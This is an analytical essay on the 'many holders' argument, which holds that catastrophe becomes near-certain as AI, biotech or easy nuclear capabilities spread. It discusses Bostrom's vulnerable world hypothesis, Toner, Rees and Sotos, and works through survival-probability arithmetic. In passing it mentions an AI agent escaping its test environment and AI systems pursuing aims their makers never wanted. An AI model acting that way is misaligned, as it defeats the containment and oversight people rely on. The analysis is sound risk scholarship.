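# Many holders of powerful AI and the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe

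## The argument and its terms

The many-holders argument is that as more states, groups and individuals become able to use a technology that can cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one seems to approach certainty, even if nearly all of them are careful and mean well. Writers on biotechnology and nanotechnology made versions of the argument decades ago. It now comes up mostly in debates about AI, because AI may help people do things that used to take rare expertise, such as breaking into critical computer networks or engineering a pathogen, and because software is easy to copy.

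The argument needs a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. In a 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set one at the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Many people who make the argument have something far smaller in mind, and it is easy to switch between the two scales without noticing. Showing that a disaster killing thousands is nearly certain does not establish much about the likelihood of one killing a billion.

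A holder, in this argument, is an actor able to use the dangerous capability from start to finish. With that settled, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some capability lets a single actor cause a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale.
2. The capability spreads until many actors hold it.
3. Each holder has some chance, in any given year, of causing the catastrophe, on purpose or otherwise.
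4. Nothing (defence, deterrence, law, surveillance) lowers that chance fast enough to make up for the growing number of holders and the passing years.
5. So, sooner or later, a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) states the core of the argument as "it only takes one individual".

*Error and Terror*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, describes a hypothetical world in which 500 people have a doomsday button on their phones. All 500 are good people who want humanity to flourish, but each has an independent 1 per cent chance of pressing the button in any decade. If a single press ends the world, the chance that it ends in the first decade is 99 per cent.

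The arithmetic is right, but a 1 per cent chance per decade of ending the world by mistake is high, not "incredibly small" as the essay describes it. Nobody has measured that chance. If it were one in a million for each of the 500 instead, the total for the decade would be about one in 2,000. The example also assumes premise 4, because the 500 act alone, with nobody watching them or able to undo the result.

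Premise 3 is hard to deny, since one in a trillion is still "some chance". The important question is how large the per-holder probability is. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, where the words "fast enough" matter. If the combined yearly chance from all holders halved every year, the total could stay modest however long the world waited, but if it settled at a fixed level, however low, a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain. In *Existential Risks*, a conference paper, the British cosmologist Martin Rees gave one reason to expect the worse case. In the 1970s a group of biologists agreed to hold off on certain genetic experiments. Rees doubted that scientists could manage the same restraint today, because the research community is much larger, more international and under more commercial pressure. He feared that whatever the rules, "anything that can be done will be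 done, somewhere". That is a reason to doubt voluntary restraint, but it leaves open whether defences might improve.

### Malice, accident and misjudgement

A holder can cause a catastrophe in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A holder of powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through malice, accident or misjudgement. An example of malice is the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with a chemical weapon. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, they wanted to bring about the end of the world. In an accident, the holder intends no harm but something goes wrong, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or an AI agent gets out of its test environment. In a misjudgement, the holder carries out its plan as intended but is wrong about the consequences.

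Rees used two categories, terror and error. IEET's essay builds on them to argue that error may be the bigger danger, because anyone who might attack on purpose could also cause a catastrophe by mistake, while most people who could make such a mistake would never attack. This shows that more people could err than attack, but not that error is the bigger danger. Someone who is trying to cause a catastrophe works around the safeguards, tries again after a failure and picks the worst moment, so one attacker may carry as much risk as a very large number of careful hobbyists. Which group matters more therefore also depends on how likely a member of each is to cause a catastrophe, and neither rate is known.

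It helps to separate accidents from misjudgements, because containment works against accidents but does little about a holder who is sure that an action is safe and so sees nothing to contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has long made this point. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) starts from the observation that hardly anyone would prefer to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and meddling governments need a world in which to pursue their aims. In a companion chapter on AI, Yudkowsky (2006) concluded that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, so the case to worry about is someone who confidently believes the button does something else. His example was a team that assembles a powerful AI from working parts without understanding how the whole functions, and assumes it will be friendly.

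Adding actors also raises the risk of misjudgement, even when all of them mean well. If each can take a harmful step alone and judges privately whether to take it, a larger group is more likely to include at least one who judges wrongly and goes ahead. This is called the unilateralist's curse. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* includes the decision to introduce rabbits to Australia among its examples. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI case in which several research groups could each publish a system with biological research skills. Most think it unwise, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and publishes. That group decides the outcome for everyone, and nobody can take the system back afterwards.

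The same paper also sorts causes into intentional, structural, accidental and internal. "Structural" covers competition that pushes firms and armies into deploying unsafe systems. This is more a pressure that makes accidents and misjudgements more frequent than a separate way of causing harm. "Internal" covers AI systems that pursue aims their makers never wanted. In the many-holders argument, harm from such a system is attributed to the holder who built or released it. It counts as an accident if the system escaped and as a misjudgement if the holder released it believing it was safe.

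### States, groups and individuals

There are about two hundred states. They have the most resources, and their enemies know where to find them, so retaliation is a real threat. Groups range from cults and criminal gangs to companies and university laboratories. Individuals are by far the most numerous and usually the weakest, and some of them have nothing to lose, so a threat of punishment would not deter them.

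Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and cite an estimate that 30,000 people now have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They claim that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access, so if AI increases that number by orders of magnitude, it increases the risk by the same factor.

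A tenfold rise in holders would mean ten times the risk if the newcomers resembled the present 30,000, but it's far from clear that they would. Most of the 30,000 trained for years among colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. People who get their expertise from an AI system would not be screened in this way, so they might be more dangerous on average. They would also be clumsier, which would make them less dangerous. The risk could therefore grow by much more than ten times, or by much less.

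### What it means to hold powerful AI

With a bomb, possession is simple. With AI there are at least three degrees of it.

The strongest way to hold powerful AI is to train the model. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training a frontier model takes enormous clusters of specialised chips, so few actors can do it. An actor who can train a model decides what it learns and which requests it refuses.

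Another way to hold a powerful AI is to possess its weights. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, modify it and remove its refusals without a company monitoring them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Weights can also be stolen or leaked.

The weakest degree of holding AI is using a model through a company's service. The user sends requests, the model runs on the company's computers, and the company can refuse requests, keep records or close the account. A very large number of people can hold AI this way. How much they can do with it depends on how well the company's safeguards work.

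These degrees change over time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the best model at a given moment, from a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any level that someone has already reached falls steeply. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, so the falling cost is the one that matters for this argument.

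Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough of it in the soil. If she is right that AI follows this pattern, premise 2 is much more likely to hold for AI than it ever was for nuclear weapons.

Someone with an AI model is a holder in the argument's sense only if they can carry out a dangerous project from start to finish. Even with the weights of a very capable model and good advice from it, they still need materials, equipment, money, practical skill and enough time without being discovered. The gap between having a model and being a holder is narrower for attacks that take place entirely on computers, and it narrows further as AI agents carry out more of the steps themselves. Counts of AI users therefore overstate the number of holders, by an amount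 that depends on the kind of harm.

### Joy, Rees and Yudkowsky

Bill Joy, co-founder and at the time chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early and widely read version of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He expected both accidents and abuses, and thought individuals and small groups would be able to cause them.

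Joy's other theme was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism or a self-replicating machine can multiply without further effort from its maker once it is released. This makes premise 1 believable for a lone individual, who could never attack a billion people one at a time. Joy considered the world lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years, had not been a molecular biologist.

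Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would let people use his three technologies for mass destruction was too strong. More than 25 years later, nobody has used any of them to kill on the scale he feared, and in biology at least, doing so would still take laboratory skill and equipment.

Rees's 2003 book, published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States, added large numbers of people to the argument. In a passage quoted in IEET's essay, he imagines "millions of independent fingers on the button" of a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrationality or error could kill everyone. The word "independent" matters because it means that one person's chance of pressing the button doesn't depend on anyone else's. A reviewer for The Spectator (2003) reported that Rees expected the new threats to come less from governments, even rogue ones, than from individuals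 and small groups with advanced technology.

Rees put civilisation's odds of surviving the century at no better than 50:50. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for the *Independent*, called that figure "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair. Rees also bet $1,000 on a more testable prediction, that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. No known attack killed anywhere near that many people. Whether an accident did depends on the origin of Covid-19, which is disputed.

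He returned to the subject in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He expected millions of people to have access to biological and cyber expertise, and asked whether the global village could cope with its village idiots when "even one could be too many". He thought the world would face the problem within ten to twenty years, which means by 2028 at the latest.

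Yudkowsky jokingly adapted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, to make a serious point. His "Moore's Law for Mad Science", according to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, holds that the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. No data support this, and destroying the world would surely take more than intelligence.

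Taken literally, though, it shows how a steady decline in difficulty can rapidly increase the number of holders. IQ scores follow a bell curve, so until the threshold reaches the average, each one-point drop adds more people than the last. About one person in 30,000 scores above 160, so a threshold at that level would mean some 250,000 holders worldwide. After about 22 years the threshold would be 145, and there would be around 11 million.

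### Toner's version

Toner sets out the argument to reject a policy that people draw from it. She describes it as a common five-step line of thinking in AI safety circles. First, AI is advancing, including in coding and scientific research. Second, at some point this could make it much easier to carry out massively harmful attacks on critical infrastructure or with new biological weapons. Third, there are enough bad actors that some will try. Fourth, society is not set up to prevent such attacks reliably, and a single one could be catastrophic. Fifth, the only way to manage the risk is therefore a hardcore nonproliferation strategy that keeps such models out of most people's hands.

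She finds the first four steps "basically right" but thinks the fifth is probably wrong. She thinks an indefinite ban on access would become more and more invasive and still fail as the capability got cheaper. She would rather strengthen society against a capability before it spreads.

The four steps Toner accepts amount to a weaker claim than the many-holders argument. They cover only malicious use, and she explicitly sets aside the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Her threshold for a catastrophe is thousands or millions of deaths, "perhaps even more", which is mostly far below Bostrom's. She concludes that people will attempt attacks and that one could succeed. Showing that a catastrophe is nearly certain would also require estimates of how often attempts succeed and how long defences will stay as weak as they are.

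She disagrees with premise 4 over defences, but without much confidence. If several new threats arrive within a few years, on top of economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

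## The easy-nukes thought experiment

The best-known version of the many-holders argument comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make.

Bostrom's thought experiment starts from a real event. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, and partly because of treaties, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom changes only how hard a bomb is to make, supposing that anyone can cause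 a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a piece of metal placed between two sheets of glass.

### How the secret gets out

Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery quiet. Other physicists are bound to have the same idea, so he has to persuade them not to publish. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Meanwhile physics keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student could make the same discovery.

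In Bostrom's version, Szilard and Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The real US government responded by building the bomb, but this one tries to ban nuclear physics without being able to explain the ban in public. Physics departments close, and the expelled students and professors try to guess the dangerous secret. Some guess correctly and share the answer to impress their colleagues. Someone who opposes the ban publishes the secret in protest, government employees let it slip, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists find it for themselves.

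Bostrom points out in a footnote that the many-holders argument applies to publishing the secret, even before anyone has built a bomb. Anyone who knows the secret can release it, and each leak adds to the number of people who can leak it again.

The government could instead try to ban the bomb's ingredients, whether glass, metal or batteries. Few people would accept such a ban until a few cities had been destroyed, and even then it wouldn't work. Civilisation can't do without metal, broken glass would lie around for decades even if the police confiscated windows, and some people would hide their batteries.

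"Nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who just want to see what happens then destroy many cities. The survivors leave the cities and live without glass or electricity, under a regime of informants, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from the ruins. The survivors still remember how the bomb works, so the danger comes back when they relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

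All these failures follow from the assumptions that the recipe is short enough to guess and that every house already has the ingredients. Real nuclear bombs require ingredients that households don't have.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

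Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features.

**Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, still happens in well-run states that try hard to prevent it. A society can survive some murders when each murderer kills one or two people, but not when each can destroy a city. In the many-holders argument, this limit on policing keeps the probability that any given holder causes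 a catastrophe above zero.

Global governance is too limited to solve coordination problems reliably, particularly where states believe their vital security is at stake. With easy nukes, this matters less than weak policing does, but it still matters because foreign laboratories would keep working after an American ban, and attackers could operate from a country that refused to police its own people.

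**Diverse motivations.** The world's large population has the usual range of human motives. Many people pursue money, status or comfort, and a few, called the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. The population therefore includes potential attackers, some of whom punishment would not deter.

The term "apocalyptic residual" fits the easy-nukes story rather loosely, because almost none of the people who destroy cities in it want civilisation to end. An extortionist who blows up a city, for example, wants money and presumably wants civilisation to survive so that he can spend it. Hundreds of people acting on private grievances and schemes could still end civilisation between them.

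The world becomes vulnerable when someone discovers the easy method, and stays vulnerable until people can afford a defence that keeps the damage acceptable or lose the ability to make the weapon. If no defence is possible and people keep that ability, the vulnerability is permanent. Nuclear weapons are a severe example because Bostrom doubts that any defence against them is possible.

He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't predict doom, since it allows that changes in policing and governance could prevent it, including the extreme surveillance for which the paper is best known.

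### Only one kind of vulnerability depends on numbers

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The easy-nukes thought experiment illustrates only type 1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.

Type 2a covers technologies that give powerful actors a reason to cause mass destruction. One example is "safe first strike", an imagined Cold War in which neither superpower could hide its submarines or protect its missiles, so whoever attacked first would suffer fairly little damage. Two frightened governments with ordinary motives would be enough to cause a catastrophe under those conditions.

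In type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage because they have an incentive to, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, with warming of 15 or 20°C. The number of people matters here too, but each one adds only a little to the total, whereas a single person with a doomsday weapon might cause the whole disaster.

Type 0 does not require bad motives. Careful people who have weighed the risks cause a disaster by using a technology with a hidden flaw. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 their successors predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, but the actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the earlier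 calculation had wrongly ruled out ignition, a single holder would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

The number of actors matters much more for type 1. If one actor in a million would use a nuclear weapon when able to, the chance that at least one of nine nuclear states is such an actor is about one in 110,000, but among a billion nuclear-armed individuals, one would expect about a thousand.

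Accidents among many holders don't fit neatly into this scheme. Suppose ten thousand laboratories each run a small, known risk of releasing something terrible. This comes closest to type 2b, if a small added risk counts as slight damage. It isn't type 1, because nobody has apocalyptic motives, or type 0, because the danger isn't a hidden flaw. The many-holders argument is therefore broader than Bostrom's type 1, because it also covers careful holders who have bad luck.

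### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom argues that how easy a weapon must be to make before it causes a catastrophe depends on how much harm each use does. He compares three cases. In "very easy nukes", anybody can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people need a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release.

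The table also gives a rough count of the successful attacks it would take to kill 1.2 billion people, which is Bostrom's figure of 15 per cent of the world's population. The deaths per attack are illustrative round numbers, not Bostrom's.

| Case | Work per weapon | Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One person, one afternoon | 1 million | 1,200 | Definitely a vulnerability |
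| Moderately easy nukes | Five people, one year | 50,000 | 24,000 | Perhaps not quite |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five people, one year | Over 1.2 billion | 1 | A vulnerability |

On these figures, devastating the world with moderately easy nukes would take 120,000 person-years of work, compared with five for bio-doom. Bostrom thinks most cities would escape destruction with moderately easy nukes, although an organisation with the resources of Aum Shinrikyo or Al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. He expects civilisation to last only a few years with bio-doom.

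Economic damage could also meet his threshold. If attackers destroyed a few hundred major cities and everyone fled the rest, world output could halve for a decade long before deaths reached 1.2 billion. That is probably why he speaks of hundreds of attackers, while the table has 1,200.

These attackers would not have to cooperate. Even with a simple recipe, building hundreds of bombs and smuggling them into hundreds of cities would be a huge task for one conspiracy, but hundreds of strangers could do it independently.

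### What the law of large numbers assumes

Bostrom says it "almost follows" from the law of large numbers that hundreds of people would each destroy a city. Under this law, the share of a large enough population that has some trait will be close to the probability that any one person has it. Elsewhere in the paper, he suggests that the people no threat could deter may well make up more than a millionth of the population, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the probability is one in a million and each person's chance is independent, the actual number will rarely differ from 8,000 by more than a couple of hundred. If 8,000 people each killed 150,000, which is near the higher estimates for Hiroshima, the total would be 1.2 billion deaths.

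The law does not establish that one person in a million would attack. For that, Bostrom relies on the variety of human character. He argues that for any action, however reckless or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. This argument is convincing that the fraction is above zero, but much less convincing about its size, which decides the outcome. If the fraction were one in ten billion, the expected number of attackers worldwide would be less than one. Bostrom cites malicious hackers, some of whom have extorted money from cities by disabling their services, as people with similar motives, but he grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer.

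He also expects the fraction to change. After the first attack, everyone would know that a person could blow up a city, and more people would think of doing it. But the survivors would also become more watchful, and he doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

Bostrom thinks that halving the residual would lower the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation might be one, ten, a hundred or several thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving a residual of 8,000 prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between 4,000 and 8,000. That range spans 0.3 orders of magnitude, while the range from 1 to 8,000 spans about 3.9, so the risk falls by 0.3/3.9, or about 8 per cent. This result depends on the even spread.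 If nearly all dangerous technologies resembled city bombs, and so needed thousands of attackers, halving the residual would help a great deal.

### The friendly world and the search for dangers

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Under this view, civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks most people in science and technology assume something like this without arguing for it, as he says he did for most of his life.

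One argument for a friendly world is that anything catastrophic and easy to make would already have arisen in nature. Ice-nine, in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. If such a thing could form easily, the argument goes, it would have formed by chance at some point in billions of years, and people wouldn't exist. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction have occurred by chance. Somebody who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising arrangements. Dangerous weapons usually come from this kind of directed search, so the fact that none has arisen by chance in nature is weak evidence that people won't make one.

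To show how hard a danger can be to notice, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and have every reason to believe their world is friendly. But burning magnesium gets hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and burn with the oxygen. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to start such a fire, it could spread across the planet. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example only needs to be plausible.

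This is a good reply to anyone who is sure that no black ball exists, but it gives no reason to think that Earth has one, and people looking for defences can also direct their search. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it is about all the technologies people might ever invent. He also came to see that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is less of a threat in a city with fire engines and building codes, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems of the people exposed to it. In a later talk, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he asks how vulnerable the world is instead of whether the hypothesis is true. That vulnerability changes as technology and institutions change.

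### Is the urn a fair picture?

Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, disputes Bostrom's urn metaphor in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that people don't draw technologies blindly, because each one grows out of earlier ones through steps that engineers can explain. He thinks researchers could therefore map the "tech tree", find the black balls in advance and not draw them. Bostrom calls giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković answers that repairing a car also looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic with a good mental map of the parts does it every day.

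The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a mechanic has seen many cars break down, but nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. Ćirković answers the worry that the tree is too complicated to map by listing experts who wrongly called something impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these experts failed to foresee developments in their own fields, so they are poor evidence that technology can be foreseen. A map would also bring back Szilard's problem, because marking the black balls would show everyone where to find them.

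Bostrom partly anticipated the objection. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, or elastic bands between them so that drawing one pulls out others. He also recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Ćirković acknowledges this passage in a footnote, calling it a "mild deviation" from the urn.

Blind drawing explains how a dangerous technology could surprise a civilisation, but the many-holders argument applies even when the danger is foreseen, so the dispute matters less to it than it might seem. Joy and Rees described the dangers of widely available biotechnology more than twenty years ago, and the relevant skills spread anyway. Foresight could still delay the danger if the people who had it agreed to hold back.

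### A bomb that is only fairly easy

There is a wide range of cases between the real bomb and the glass-and-battery bomb. If a bomb had needed uranium, but unenriched uranium had been enough, almost any state that wanted a bomb in 1950 could have had one, and so could a few rebel armies and criminal gangs. Governments would have guarded the mines, with some success, because uranium is much easier to control than glass. But there are deposits on several continents, and some uranium would have escaped government control.

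That world would probably have lost cities. With no intercontinental missiles yet and few long-range bombers, an attacker might have hidden a bomb in a ship, leaving the victim unsure whom to retaliate against. The great powers might have kept their empires to control the mines. A nuclear explosion every few years would be horrible, but it would fall far short of killing 15 per cent of humanity. Nuclear use could therefore be nearly certain in such a world while a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale remained unlikely.

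Nielsen (2025) makes a similar distinction in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence. He thinks a world with fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps avoid using the weapons, but one with thousands of rogue nuclear actors cannot. He also thinks even easy nukes would not directly threaten human extinction, though a small attack might set off a full exchange between major powers. That possibility is the best reason not to take too much comfort from the fairly easy bomb. It also means the outcome depends on how a few large states react, as well as on the number of holders.

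### What it proves about the actual world

The thought experiment makes a strong case that a catastrophe would be very likely if a weapon were that destructive, that easy to make and impossible to defend against, and if policing and human motives stayed as they are. Bostrom stipulates the many-holders argument's premises about the destructive capability, its spread and the lack of any adequate defence, so he only has to argue that some holders would use the weapon.

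*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, argues that good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with an engineered pandemic. A commenter replied that a type 1 vulnerability is by definition one that devastates civilisation by default, so anybody who assumes one has already assumed that such protections fail. The essay's author answered that this makes the need for surveillance trivially true. Both have a point, and their exchange shows that the definition can't settle whether any real technology meets it.

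Nuclear weapons are still hard to build, mainly because they require fissile material, which states control fairly well. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said in the 1970s that there was a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the remark led at least two people to work out plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody built one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that simulation tools and precision manufacturing are becoming easier to get, and that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a weapons programme needs. The programme would still have to obtain fissile material, which a language model can't supply.

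Other technologies may have no such bottleneck. In November 2025, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* found no sign that AI had yet enabled individuals or small groups to seriously threaten society's survival, but cautioned that this might reflect only the technology of the time. Three months later, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen judged that bioengineering had made world-changing destruction "plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost". The two assessments are compatible, since something can be plausible before anyone has shown that it works. Neither estimates how many people could complete such a project or how many they could kill. Bostrom could choose both numbers for his hypothetical bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.

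## How the probability grows with the number of holders

Nobody knows how many holders a real technology has or how likely each one is to cause a catastrophe. But the arithmetic that combines those two numbers is simple, and it shows which assumptions the many-holders argument depends on.

### The formula

Suppose there are N holders, each with the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and nothing one of them does affects the others. One holder gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Two holders both do so with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N with probability (1 − p)^N. To get through y years, the world has to be this lucky y times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^(Ny). The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever is left over:

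1 − (1 − p)^(Ny)

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718. That gives a handier version:

1 − e^(−Npy)

The product Npy is the expected number of catastrophes if the world could carry on as before after each one. In IEET's example of 500 people with doomsday buttons, Npy for the first decade is 500 × 1 per cent, or 5, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3 per cent.

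The median survival time is how long it takes for the probability that a catastrophe has happened to reach one half. The formula gives about 0.7/(Np) years. The table shows the results when p is one in a million.

| Holders | Risk in 1 year | Risk in 10 years | Risk in 100 years | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 6,900 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 69 years |
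| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% | Practically 100% | 8 months |

N and y appear in the formula only as a product, the number of holder-years, so 10,000 holders over a century carry the same risk as a million holders in one year.

When the risk is small, it rises almost in proportion to the number of holders. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 holders roughly doubles the yearly risk, from 1 to 2 per cent. Going from one million to two million raises it only from 63 to 86 per cent, because the risk cannot exceed 100 per cent.

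Only the high figures in the table depend on the holders being independent. Boole's inequality guarantees that the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the individual chances, however the holders are connected. So if Npy is 1 per cent, the risk is at most 1 per cent. The 99 per cent in IEET's example, however, depends on the phones being independent. Suppose the 500 phones run the same software, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance of a bug that presses all the buttons at once. Each phone is as dangerous as before, but the chance of a catastrophe is now 1 per cent. Real accidents can have shared causes too, though rarely to this extent.

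The number of holders is also unlikely to stay fixed. Suppose it starts at 1,000 and doubles every two years, with p still one in a million. The median survival time would then be about 16 years, when there would be some 240,000 holders, compared with 693 years if the number stayed at 1,000. Making every holder ten times safer would add less than seven years, because the number of holders would grow tenfold in that time. To keep the risk from rising, safety would have to keep improving for as long as the number of holders kept growing.

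### Cooper and Sotos

Two researchers used this reasoning to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen an alien civilisation even though the galaxy seems to have had room and time for many. Cooper (2013) argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that any civilisation capable of spaceflight will almost immediately work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then use that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

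The researcher Sotos quotes estimates of the danger by Cooper, a mathematician at the University of South Carolina, that imply about a thousand attacks a year, far more than anything on record. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year. Many were hoaxes or threats, and only one killed anybody.

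Cooper was writing about a time when the technology is everywhere, so the past record does not refute him, but his conclusion is very sensitive to the number of attacks per year. At a success rate of one in 14,000, the median survival time would be about ten years with a thousand attacks a year and about 10,000 years with one attack a year.

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, developed the model further in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019, first posted in 2017). He estimated that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about human psychology. In his model, half of the remaining civilisations die out in each median survival time. After 80 such periods only about one in 10^24 is left, which would be enough to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

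Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applied the same formula to several possible numbers of holders. He assumed that they act independently and all have the same constant p, which he set at one in a million a year, though he said this was probably too low. With 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, the median survival time is 231 years, and with 30,000 it is 23 years.

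He estimated the real number by counting the people who had written at least five scientific articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He found about 180,000, which lowers the median to 3.8 years.

This figure counts people who publish about genetics, and probably at most a small fraction of them could create a civilisation-ending disease from start to finish. Sotos calls the figure a proxy and the section speculative. He also makes an estimate that treats money as the obstacle. If a project would cost $1 billion, the holders would be the 2,755 people and families who had that much in 2021, and the median survival time would be 251 years. His two estimates of N differ by a factor of 65, and so do the survival times.

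The years since then provide a rough test. If all 180,000 had been holders from the end of 2015 to the end of 2026, they would have accumulated about two million holder-years. With p at one in a million, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is 14 per cent, which is low but not low enough to rule out that value. With p at one in 100,000, the chance is about one in 400 million. So p was well below one in 100,000, or most of the 180,000 were not holders, or both. The same reasoning can limit estimates of other risks. A constant 7 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war from 1949 onwards would have made a war 99 per cent likely by 2019.

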